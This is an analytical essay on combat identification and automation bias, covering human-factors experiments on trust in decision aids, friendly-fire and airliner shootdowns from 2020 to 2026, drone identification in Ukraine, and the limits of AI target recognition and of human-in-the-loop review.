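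An experiment on underwater mine detection had a similar result. People who knew the false-alarm rate of an automatic recognition system trusted it more and kept a steadier criterion. Those who did not know the rate shifted their criterion with the number of false alarms the system made.

Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) then compared ways of displaying an aid's reliability during the task. The study is usually described as finding that people relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined the aid's answer with its reliability than when they had to look for the two separately. This makes sense because someone with a few seconds to decide may never look at a second display. Rogers's adviser on *Vincennes* did not look at an altitude reading directly in front of him.

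Reliability displays have a serious practical weakness. An experimenter sets the reliability in a laboratory, but in war it depends on how many transponders have failed that day, how many allies lack the equipment and how many enemies are nearby. No display could have shown the Patriot crews of 2003 their rate of false missile tracks, because nobody knew it. A precise but outdated figure could be worse than none if crews adjusted to it as well as Wang's participants did.

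*Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011) describes an experiment in which 24 people were given an IFF device or a display of friendly positions. A delay of only ten seconds in the data led to more false alarms. Updates from the Army's real tracking system in Iraq were often minutes late.

Experiments with real weapons are rare. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, twelve military police soldiers fired M16 rifles on a range while wearing goggles that let through different amounts of light. The identification system on the rifle was right either every time or 60% of the time. Both the goggles and the system's reliability affected the soldiers' performance. This is some evidence that reliability matters to more than just students at computer screens, but twelve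 soldiers are too few to estimate dependably how much it matters.

### Knowing a little about AI

The largest experiment tested whether experience with AI makes people more or less willing to take its advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries across North America, Europe, Asia and Oceania, including China and Russia. Participants used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary.

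After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant identified ten partly hidden aircraft, with either 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds, a "team member" then recommended an answer, and the participant could change their own. The team member was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and had either completed extensive testing and training or was still going through it.

Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one score. People with the lowest scores had a 20% chance of changing their answer after advice from the AI. The chance was 25% for people with moderate scores and 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that complete beginners are wary of AI, people who know a little become overconfident in it (the Dunning–Kruger effect), and people who know more learn when to doubt it.

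The pattern is believable, but the experiment does not show that learning about AI caused it, because people who know a lot about AI also differ from others in many other ways. The top of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 of more than 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly.

Changing an answer on the aid's advice does not by itself show automation bias. The experimenters chose at random whether the recommendation was right or wrong, so the aid was no more accurate than a coin toss, and a change could correct a mistake as easily as cause one. The results for people who had done badly in practice are better evidence that knowledge of AI helped. When advice led them to change an answer, the change was right about half the time among those with little background in AI and nearly 70% of the time among those with the most.

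Many participants could barely do the task. On average, participants got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, and guessing would have given 2.5. Those who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice about 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. Following a supposedly well-tested algorithm is sensible for someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart.

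Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. In a statistical model restricted to rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates were about 8% and 18%.

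Cadets therefore followed bad advice less than half as often as the public, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may be the reason. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right compared with 52% for the public, but the difference in following bad advice remained after the model allowed for this. However, the surveys were three years apart, and in that time chatbots had given millions of people first-hand experience of AI mistakes. The model also showed no effect of AI background on following wrong advice, which is hard to reconcile with the curve in the earlier survey, though the model covered far fewer people.

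The comparison also appears to show that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than overtrust. This figure is probably misleading. Nine versions of each round were equally likely, and four of them included AI advice, so the expected number of easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice is:

236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524

The cadets' percentages are calculated out of 516 rounds, which is close to every round with AI advice. But only rounds in which the AI's advice differed from the cadet's answer can show distrust. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, received matching advice and kept the same answer would apparently count as having rejected correct advice. It is therefore still unclear how often cadets overruled advice that was right.

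Kahn and colleagues also describe *Vincennes* as a case in which Aegis identified an airliner and the crew rejected the identification. The investigation does not support this, because Aegis could not identify an aircraft's type.

### Fast answers and persuasive explanations

Time pressure was part of almost every shootdown, and a few recent experiments have varied it directly. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026) had 17 people watch the view from a simulated drone in poor light and decide whether objects on the ground were targets. They were helped by one of two AIs, which put a red frame around each object it classified as a target and a blue frame around the rest. One AI responded at once and was right 78% of the time, while the other took roughly a second longer and was right 90% of the time. Participants had about two and a half seconds to respond.

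When the AI was wrong, people were right 50.2% of the time with the fast AI and 61.1% with the slow one. Baker and colleagues attribute the lower figure to "blind compliance" with an instant answer, but people who complied blindly would have been wrong every time the AI was, and these participants were right about half the time. The slow AI was also more accurate, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of speed from that of reliability. The description of the method is also inconsistent, since one passage divides the trials by type of AI and another by workload.

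A more useful comparison is between the people and the AI working alone. When the AI was right, participants were right 87.1% of the time with the fast one and 90.3% with the slow one. Their overall accuracy should therefore have been about:

Fast AI: 0.78 × 87.1% + 0.22 × 50.2% ≈ 79%

Slow AI: 0.90 × 90.3% + 0.10 × 61.1% ≈ 87%

With the fast AI, adding a person raised accuracy by about one percentage point over the AI's own 78%, but with the slow AI, it lowered accuracy by about three points. Participants corrected some of the AI's mistakes, but they also overruled enough of its correct answers to cancel most or all of the benefit. A human check is still worth having if the mistakes people catch are the worst ones, but this experiment did not measure whether they were.

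Evidence from medicine suggests that time pressure makes bad advice more damaging without making people accept it more often. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested this with an AI aid for pathology, the examination of tissue for disease. A countdown did not significantly change how often participants followed wrong advice, but it increased the weight they gave to advice and made the resulting errors worse. According to the study, doctors usually feel pressure from a heavy caseload rather than a clock, but a countdown is more realistic for an air-defence crew with a minute to decide.

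Explanations may increase uncritical trust, though designers often propose them as a remedy for it. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people online to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone. Others received an AI recommendation that was right 70% of the time, and some of those also got an explanation and signs of how uncertain the AI was. Another group could explore the evidence with the AI's help but got no recommendation.

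Overall accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who received a recommendation needed less evidence to accept a theme than people working alone. Their criterion was lower by 0.19, or by 0.34 if the recommendation came with an explanation. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had about the same criterion as people working alone, but took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who received only a recommendation. Knowing more about this kind of task improved people's sensitivity but did not prevent the drop in criterion.

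If an explanation lowered the criterion of the gunner in the earlier example by 0.34, he would fire on about 17% of friends instead of 10%. Nobody has shown that an explanation would have this effect on a gunner. The word puzzle had no lives at stake, and its participants started out extremely cautious, so a lower criterion may have brought some of them closer to a sensible balance. But in both this experiment and that of Dzindolet and colleagues, explanations made people more willing to go along with an aid without making them reliably better at spotting its mistakes.

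Clearer cues can have a similar drawback. In an experiment on visual search with head-mounted displays, arrows and small maps showing where to look helped people more than pictures of the target did. But on the rare occasions when the most helpful cue was wrong, people more often followed it without examining the image properly.

### When enemies are rare

In these experiments, enemies or targets were usually common. On patrol or in a one-sided air war they are scarce, and a good observer should then demand much stronger evidence. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful and *p* is the share of targets that are enemies, the criterion that causes the fewest errors is:

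c = ln[(1 − p) ÷ p] ÷ d'

With equal numbers of friends and enemies, this gives a criterion of zero. If only 1% of targets are enemies, the gunner with a sensitivity of 2.93 should raise his criterion from −0.18 to about 1.57. Among 1,000 targets, he would fire on nine or ten of the 10 enemies and on 99 friends with his old criterion. With the new one, he would fire on only about one friend, but about five of the enemies would escape.

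Few commanders would order a crew to let half of all attackers through, and they would be right not to when an attack could kill hundreds of people. The alternative is to raise the gunner's sensitivity, which an aid can do if it gives him information he lacks. An aid that only adds another alert may slow him down. In one speeded task where the frequency of targets varied, people worked less efficiently with an automated aid than without it.

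### Students, cadets and crews

Trained crews know their equipment better than students do and work in teams, so they may catch mistakes that a student would miss. They also have orders to follow and reputations and comrades to protect, and they may have been awake all night. Comparisons between soldiers and civilians rarely isolate the effect of training. In *Leading the Convoy*, 126 students and 29 members of special operations forces did the same route-planning task, with conflicting advice from a person and a machine. The students' average age was 19 and the soldiers' was 38, so any difference between the groups could be due to age as easily as to military experience.

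The rarity of errors in real aids is a bigger obstacle. In the drone experiment, each participant made 300 decisions, and the AI was wrong in dozens of them. If an aid misidentified only one friendly aircraft in 10,000, as in the earlier Patriot example, an average of about 33 participants would have to complete the whole experiment before one of them saw an error. Experimenters therefore have little choice but to make the aid much less accurate than a real one.

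As a result, the experiments probably underestimate overreliance on good equipment. A participant who sees a mistake every few minutes learns to be careful, while a Patriot operator might serve for years without seeing one. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people followed bad advice more often when an aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The rates from these experiments, such as 8% of cadets' rounds or half of the drone operators' trials, therefore can't be used to predict rates for a crew in combat. The direction of an effect is more likely to hold in combat, especially when it appears across different tasks and groups of people, as the benefit of knowing an aid's reliability has.

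Armed forces could get better estimates by planting rare, realistic errors in the routine training of real crews, without warning them, and recording who notices. The Army could not have done this with Patriot before the 2003 invasion, because its training equipment could not reproduce the false tracks.

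## Missiles, drones and crowded skies: misidentification from 2020 to 2026

Air-defence crews have continued to shoot down airliners and friendly jets since 2020, often while watching for missiles or drones. Investigators have published detailed findings on some of these cases, but information on the most recent ones comes mainly from short official statements and press reports that cite unnamed sources.

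### Flight 752 and the misaligned radar

On 8 January 2020 a missile unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 minutes after it left Tehran for Kyiv, killing all 176 people aboard. Earlier that night Iran had fired ballistic missiles at US forces in Iraq in retaliation for an American drone strike that killed the IRGC commander Qassem Suleimani. Iranian troops expected the United States to strike back, according to The National.

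Iran raised its air-defence alert at around 4 a.m., which meant the military had to authorise departures. World of Aviation reports that the military cleared Flight 752 at 6.10. AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020) adds that the clearance came from the Air Defense Coordination Center. Iran's air defences had therefore approved the flight minutes before one of their launchers fired on it.

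The launcher was a Tor-M1, a tracked vehicle that carries both a radar and missiles. Its crew had recently moved it. In July 2020, Iran's civil aviation authority reported that the crew had not realigned the radar properly and that its directions were wrong by 107 degrees.

A mobile radar measures a target's direction relative to its own vehicle, so placing the target on a map also requires the vehicle's heading. If the heading is set wrong by 107 degrees, every target appears rotated around the vehicle by that angle, while its distance, altitude and speed remain correct.

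Binnie (2020), writing for the defence publisher Janes, noticed that the Iranian report gave the airliner's false bearing as 52 degrees in the text and 56 on a map. If this figure was the aircraft's apparent course, its real course was:

52° − 107° + 360° = 305°

A course of 305 degrees is north-west, which fits a flight leaving for Kyiv, while 52 degrees is north-east. The aircraft therefore appeared to the crew to be flying towards Tehran from the south-west, when it was leaving the city's main international airport.

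The misalignment did not affect the measured distance, so it could not have made a receding aircraft appear to approach the launcher. By the usual account, the launcher was north-west of the airport, so the airliner really was getting closer. The best sign that the airliner was harmless was its position on a normal route out of a civilian airport, and the misalignment hid this.

The false position was also far from the real one. For an aircraft 10 kilometres from the launcher, the gap would have been:

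2 × 10 km × sin(107° ÷ 2) ≈ 16 km

If an operator had asked whether an airliner was at the position on his screen, he could have been told, correctly, that there was none. Staff at Barking Creek may have similarly checked the wrong place in 1939. The operator's crew could still have found the fault by comparing their screen with known flights, because other departing airliners would also have appeared in the wrong place.

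According to Iran, the operator was required to contact a coordination centre to verify the target and get approval before firing. He did not get through, and by the usual account he fired less than a minute after detecting the aircraft. DW reports that the launcher fired two missiles, and quotes the aviation authority as saying that the misalignment "initiated a hazard chain".

Canada, which had lost many citizens and residents in the shootdown, set up its own forensic team to examine this explanation. The team's report, *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752*, published in June 2021, drew on intelligence as well as public evidence. According to press accounts, the team found no evidence of a premeditated attack but held Iran's authorities responsible for poor control of their missile units and for leaving the airspace open.

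Canada's Forensic Team also said that Iran had not provided enough information to establish whether the launcher belonged to a larger battery, where the coordination centre was, or what role it had in the IRGC's chain of command. These details matter because a neighbouring launcher with a correctly aligned radar would have shown the aircraft in a different place, but an operator working alone would not have had that comparison.

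The misalignment explanation is plausible and fits the geometry. But the figures come from Iran, whose forces fired the missiles, and anyone who knew the airliner's real course could have calculated a misalignment to match. Even if the explanation is correct, Iran could have prevented the deaths by closing its airspace to airliners that night, which would not have required identifying anything.

### The *Gettysburg* and the returning jets

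Early on 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired missiles at two US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier USS *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The first jet's two crew members ejected just before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet. The cruiser also tracked a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025).

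The *Gettysburg* carried the Aegis combat system, as the *Vincennes* had in 1988. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* describes the cruiser as the most advanced of its class, after a modernisation that included its air defences. The Navy released its investigation in December 2025 with many passages blacked out.

The carrier had launched its first strikes on the Houthis, an Iran-backed force in Yemen, a few hours earlier. The Houthis responded sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. According to a US official cited in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, the carrier's group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, and had reports of more drones in the air.

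The *Gettysburg* was in charge of the group's air defence, but it had not helped plan the strikes and had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. Commanders reassigned some strike jets to defend the ships, which surprised the cruiser's captain. Air Force Times (2025) reports that he called his superiors to express concern. The carrier air wing's air-defence briefing had not reached every unit.

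The ship had several ways to recognise the returning jets, and most of them were working badly. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists the faults that investigators found:

- The IFF equipment sometimes showed old replies, failed to display replies in Mode 5, the newer encrypted mode, or did not match replies to the tracks that ships shared with one another.
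- Link 16, the data network over which friendly aircraft report their positions, had failed repeatedly. That evening it was down for about three hours.
- The crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it shortly before the missile launches.
- A radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its own radar.

The new watch in the control room did not know about the IFF fault. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the crew changed shifts while the jets were returning, and that the jets appeared on the new operators' screens as unknown contacts. Some of the crew thought all friendly aircraft had already landed.

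That misunderstanding greatly changed what a missing reply seemed to mean. Suppose that 10% of the aircraft approaching the ship are hostile and never reply. If the IFF system recognises 98% of friends, an aircraft that doesn't reply has an 85% chance of being hostile. If the system recognises only 20% of friends, the chance is 12%:

0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 12%

The operators would see the same symbol in both cases. They needed to know the condition of their equipment that night, and the previous watch or the ship's technicians could have told them.

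Expectation was probably part of the reason the crew mistook an unknown aircraft for a missile. A jet returning to a carrier flies towards the ships and descends, as an attacking cruise missile might. The Houthis had just fired cruise missiles, and the crew thought no more friendly aircraft were coming.

### Five minutes without a cease-fire

At 11.25 p.m. GMT, a military lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly symbols where the display had earlier shown an enemy cruise missile. Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the staff officer supervising the battle gave no order to cease or hold fire, according to Air Force Times.

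The *Gettysburg* fired at the second jet about a minute after firing at the first. Investigators found that the admiral in charge of the group should have intervened to prevent the second shot, and that people across the group had enough information and time to stop the whole incident.

The jets' crews had less time. The first crew initially thought the missile was chasing a drone, then realised they were the target when it changed course towards them. The second crew had just seen the first missile explode, so they sped away on afterburners and kept a hand on the ejection handle. TWZ says the second missile's motor burned out before it passed them and fell into the sea, while The Washington Times says it deactivated before impact. Neither account shows that an order from the ship saved the second crew.

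The Navy put most of the blame on the captain, whose decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", as Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports. Investigators also criticised sailors and officers for relying too much on the ship's technology and for not speaking up. The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists poor joint training and weak cohesion as contributing factors but does not mention the equipment.

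A senior officer told reporters that the IFF software problem had affected other ships too, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown to correct faults in Aegis. But more than 30 US warships fought around the Red Sea, and this was the most serious friendly-fire incident of the campaign, so the software fault alone can't explain why the *Gettysburg* fired. The crew's unfamiliarity with the carrier's plans and the change of watch probably made the fault much more dangerous.

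Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, published a more detailed explanation in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* in February 2025, ten months before the Navy released its report. He wrote that one operator had received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet, but that the crew then reduced the radar coverage for the helicopter, lost the jet and labelled it an incoming missile when they detected it again. Another operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions and reported this by pressing a button, but the message got stuck in the computer.

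Eyer relied on unnamed sources. The Navy's findings support his account of the IFF faults and the reduced radar coverage, but the claims about the two operators remain unconfirmed. If he was right, the ship correctly identified the jet twice and lost the identification both times. He also wrote that the system automatically sends a Mode 5 query before a launch and blocks the shot if it receives a valid reply. That safeguard would not have worked if the reply never reached the part of the computer that controlled firing.

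Eyer said that IFF replies, position reports and reports of radar emissions could all get stuck in the same computer system. One fault could therefore have blocked three sources that seemed independent, and adding a fourth that used the same system would hardly have helped.

### Allies in the same sky

Allied forces in the same campaign do not always share flight plans or a data network. In February 2024 a German warship in the Red Sea fired missiles at an American MQ-9 Reaper, a surveillance and attack drone. Business Insider reported that they missed because of a technical fault in the ship's radar system. By the usual account, the Germans had asked their allies whether the drone was theirs, and nobody had claimed it. A Reaper is large enough to carry a transponder, so its size does not explain why the ship failed to identify it.

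A mistake over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, during the American campaign against Iran, led to much heavier losses. Three US F-15E fighters went down at 7.03 a.m. local time. US Central Command's statement *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" and said that Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones had been attacking at the time. All six crew members ejected safely, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident.

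Press reports soon attributed the losses to a Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) traces this account to *The Wall Street Journal*, which cited three people familiar with the initial reports. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* adds that a single Hornet may have fired three missiles while responding to Iranian drones.

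Air Data News points out that the Hornet account does not necessarily contradict CENTCOM, which had not specified whether the missiles came from the ground or the air. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* found the account consistent with the damage to one aircraft but could not confirm it. The survival of all six airmen also suggested to TWZ that small missiles had hit the jets from behind. If those missiles were heat-seeking, the crews might have had no warning and no chance to identify themselves by radio.

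In September, Valduga (2026) reported in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, listed all three jets as friendly-fire losses. This supports the original finding but does not establish why the jets were shot down. CENTCOM did not say in its statement whether the F-15Es' transponders were working or whether anyone had queried them. If one pilot did fire all three missiles, he may have acted three times on a single mistaken identification.

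In another case, on December 4, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after what CENTCOM called "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reports that the pilot was in good condition and that it was unclear whether anything had hit the jet. Aviation Week's *Friendly Fire Caused U.S. Air Force F-16 Crash Near Iran* describes the incident as a shootdown. The pilot may have ejected before impact, as the first Super Hornet crew did in 2024.

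CENTCOM's finding is preliminary. CENTCOM said the incident followed Iranian drone and missile attacks on shipping and American forces, but it had not explained how one US aircraft came to target another.

Civilian aircraft face the same danger. On 25 December 2024, Russian air defences damaged an Azerbaijan Airlines jet near Grozny, in southern Russia, during a Ukrainian drone attack. The jet crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people aboard. In October 2025 President Vladimir Putin acknowledged that Russian missiles had exploded near the plane. A drone attack puts missile crews on alert and can continue for hours along routes that airliners use, which puts airliners at risk even though they look nothing like small drones.

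### Why small drones are hard to identify

Cost is the simplest obstacle to putting a transponder on every small drone. The Army's tank transponder in the 1990s cost roughly $66,000 per vehicle. Many of the attack drones used in Ukraine cost around $500, so one of those transponders would cost as much as about 130 drones. Modern equipment is smaller, but even a 200-gram transponder is a heavy load for a popular quadcopter that weighs about 900 grams. The transponder also needs power, which shortens the flight.

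Many of these drones fly one way into enemy territory. If they carried encrypted transponders, the enemy would regularly recover them from wrecks. Designers can make the codes expire quickly or erase themselves, but armed forces would still have to distribute fresh codes to thousands of disposable aircraft.

Large numbers also make it more common for replies to overlap, which can happen in the older modes when two aircraft in the same beam are within about 3 kilometres of each other in range. Suppose that *N* drones are spread at random over 30 kilometres of the beam and all answer the same query. Ignoring the ends of the beam, the chance that a particular drone's reply arrives without any overlap is roughly:

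(1 − 6/30)^(N − 1)

The chance is 80% with two drones, 13% with ten and about 1% with 20. Newer modes reduce the problem, but a receiver still has to sort many more signals than it would from a few crewed aircraft.

Recognising the model helps little in Ukraine because both sides fly the same Chinese-made quadcopters. They also capture and reuse each other's equipment.

Soldiers also have little time to investigate. A drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour covers 300 metres in about 11 seconds. And a mistaken shot at a small drone does far less harm than one at a crewed aircraft. Suppose that losing a friendly drone costs $500, and that an enemy drone that gets through does $50,000 worth of damage on average. Firing is then worthwhile if the chance that the drone is hostile exceeds:

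500 ÷ (50,000 + 500) ≈ 1%

By this calculation, a soldier should shoot at almost any drone he cannot identify, as long as he won't hit anything else. But over time, an army that follows this rule may destroy many of its own drones, including some that were warning its soldiers of an attack. The rule also becomes dangerous when gunners apply it to larger aircraft.

### How Ukraine separates its own drones from Russia's

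Ukrainian units rely heavily on telling one another about their drone flights. Crews give neighbouring units and jamming teams the time, area and radio frequencies of a mission, often through messaging groups. They can also share information on Delta, Ukraine's digital battlefield map. In 2025 the defence ministry reportedly began introducing a Delta tool called Mission Control for recording drone missions. This is procedural identification. Like a safe corridor for aircraft, it fails when a crew changes its plan or the warning does not reach the soldiers below.

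Coordination with jamming teams is particularly important because a jammer disrupts any drone that uses the affected frequencies, whether friendly or enemy. If both sides use the same frequencies and equipment, the jammer's sensitivity, as defined in signal detection theory, is zero.

Suppose 100 friendly and 50 enemy drones cross an area each day, and a jammer brings down 80% of both. It brings down 40 enemy drones and 80 friendly ones. If the jamming team switches it off for half the day and friendly crews fly only during those hours, it brings down no friendly drones. But if enemy flights are spread evenly through the day, it brings down only 20 enemy drones. The enemy can also detect when the jamming stops and send drones then.

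Troops can sometimes identify a drone from its own video. Many cheap attack drones send unencrypted video to their pilots, and portable detectors can intercept and display it. A soldier who recognises his own trench on the screen has good reason to think the drone is about to attack him. The video is less useful when the drone is crossing unfamiliar ground, since a friendly reconnaissance drone might be filming the same fields.

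By 2025 both sides were also using large numbers of drones controlled through a thin optical fibre that unwinds behind them. These drones do not use radio for video or control, so the detectors cannot intercept their video and jammers cannot break the link to the pilot. A friendly crew can fly one through its own side's jamming, but soldiers who see it overhead have to rely on a warning from that crew or the direction of the fibre to tell whose it is.

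## Which lessons carry over to AI identification

Transponders, flight notices and intercepted video all depend on somebody sending a signal. When there is no signal, armed forces increasingly use software trained on examples to recognize tanks, launchers and attack drones. This is still non-cooperative identification, like identifying an aircraft by the radar echo from its jet engines, except that people don't specify which features to look for.

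### How learned recognition works

Patriot's criteria in 2003 were fixed rules. Engineers had chosen what the computer would measure and set the limits. The rule for anti-radiation missiles was too broad, but an engineer could have read it before the war and worked out that a descending Tornado might fit it.

A learned recogniser is usually a neural network, a long chain of calculations containing millions of adjustable numbers. Developers repeatedly show it labelled pictures, measure how wrong its answers are, and change the numbers slightly to reduce the error. No line of code in the finished network defines a tank. Developers can read every number in it and still not know how it will label an unfamiliar picture, so they have to rely on tests.

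For each type it knows, the network calculates a raw score, *z*. A common final step, called softmax, turns the scores into percentages:

share for one type = exp(*z* for that type) ÷ sum of exp(*z*) over all types

Suppose a network is trained to recognize only tanks, trucks and missile launchers. A clear picture of a tank gets raw scores of 6, 4 and 3. A combine harvester, which resembles none of the three, gets −2, −4 and −5. The formula that converts scores to percentages depends only on the gaps between them, which are the same in both cases, so the network labels both objects "tank, 84%". The three percentages must add up to 100, so the network can't answer "none of these" unless its developers add that option. An ordinary IFF set, by contrast, leaves an aircraft that doesn't reply marked as unknown.

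Performance can also fall sharply when conditions differ from those in the training pictures. Defense One reported in December 2021 on an experimental US Air Force program trained to find missiles using pictures taken at an angle. On pictures taken from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25% of the time, though its own estimate of its accuracy was about 90%. The general who described the test called it "confidently wrong". In February 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, while Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding targets in images and other data, did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow.

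Those figures are old for AI, and a network trained on more winter pictures should do better in snow. But an average can hide the same problem in a newer system. If a network is right 90% of the time in clear weather and 30% of the time in snow, a test in which 5% of the pictures show snow gives:

0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 30% = 87%

In a winter campaign where 80% of the pictures show snow, the same network would be right 42% of the time.

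An enemy can create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, describes a test in which engineers spent days training a detector on Marines walking about. The Marines then tried to approach it unnoticed. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. The detector missed them all, though a human sentry would probably have noticed a moving box.

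Researchers have also computed printed patterns that make a network overlook an aircraft in an overhead image. Such patterns may fail at another angle or against another network, and an ordinary decoy is often simpler. The US policy on autonomous weapons listed spoofing and decoys among possible causes of failure as early as 2012, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Recognizing a tank by its shape lacks the protection that encryption gives a transponder, because the enemy can see the shape.

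### What forces use it for

Some attack drones in Ukraine use learned recognition to finish an attack after jamming cuts the pilot's link. The pilot selects a target on the screen, and the drone follows it for the last few hundred metres. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of such attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. These rates measure how often drones hit the targets pilots chose, whether or not the pilots chose correctly.

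Other software, such as Maven, works much earlier in the process, combining pictures and reports to suggest targets to staff, who may be far from any weapon. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (2026) links the debate over US policy to the Pentagon's use of AI systems in operations in Venezuela and Iran, and quotes a defence official's assurance that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

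That assurance covers less than it seems to if the software has already determined what the human will see. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that software which combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. The shootdowns support this view. The missile that hit Iran Air 655 worked properly, and the fatal error was a label someone had attached to the track minutes earlier. But a broad definition could bring much ordinary staff software under weapons review.

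A setting may also be all that separates a weapon that needs a person from one that does not. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and only policy keeps them semi-autonomous in the field. Patriot crews could make a similar change with a switch.

Public sources rarely report how often a fielded system labels a civilian or friendly object as a target, which is the most important number for identification. Readers can't calculate it from attack success rates.

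### The argument from precedent

People who cite the older shootdowns as a warning about AI usually rely on some version of this argument:

1. A machine's label changes how people judge the rest of the evidence.
2. Errors too rare to show up in tests still kill people when a system makes enough decisions.
3. The person who approves an attack often has too little time, or no evidence apart from the machine's.
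4. Requiring a person to approve each attack is therefore a weak safeguard by itself.

There is good evidence for the modest claim that labels affect people's judgement, but people do not always follow them. Patriot officers held fire when 15 missiles appeared on their screen at once, and students in laboratories have ignored aids that were more accurate than they were. Labels can also come from people. A sailor on the *Vincennes* typed in "F-14", and the screen displayed his mistake in the same way as the radar's correct measurements.

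AI could make labels more persuasive by writing fluent reasons for them. In two of the earlier experiments, explanations increased people's reliance on an aid.

The claim that rare errors add up across many identifications is hard to dispute because it is arithmetic. If 1,000 drones each make 10 identifications a day with an error rate of one in 10,000, they will make an average of one mistake a day.

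For learned systems, the average may matter less than how the mistakes cluster. A thousand drones with the same network also share its blind spots. Suppose the network makes no mistakes on 99 days out of 100, but on the remaining day relief workers arrive in a type of vehicle it does not know, and 1% of its identifications are wrong:

10,000 × 0.01 = 100 mistakes in one day

The long-run average is still one a day. A tester who samples ordinary days would find nothing wrong, and commanders might learn of the problem only after dozens of attacks. People can share a mistake too, as the gunners at Sicily did, but they don't all have exactly the same training and memories.

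However, if human crews made one mistake in every 1,000 identifications, the drones in this example would make a tenth as many. A complaint that AI will make thousands of errors means little without an estimate of the number people would have made in the same encounters.

Lack of time is the part of the argument that generalizes least. The Patriot crews had very little time, but the F-15 pilots over Iraq and the bomber's crew over Zabul had enough to check again. In all of these cases, the people checking the identification had little separate evidence or did not use it.

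AI may give people more time for each decision, because software can suggest a target hours before an attack. But it can also use up that time by suggesting more targets. In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was male. According to the report, the officers knew that about 10% of the labels were wrong, which would be up to about 3,700 people.

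The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts examined each target independently. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, but whether analysts worked independently is the right question, because twenty seconds could be enough to confirm a separate, well-documented case against someone, though not to build one.

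The conclusion therefore holds when the person sees only what the machine provides. Suppose a system makes 100 mistaken nominations, and a person must approve each one before it goes through. A reviewer with separate evidence might catch 80 of them and let 20 through, while a reviewer who looks at the same blurred picture as the system might catch 20 and let 80 through.

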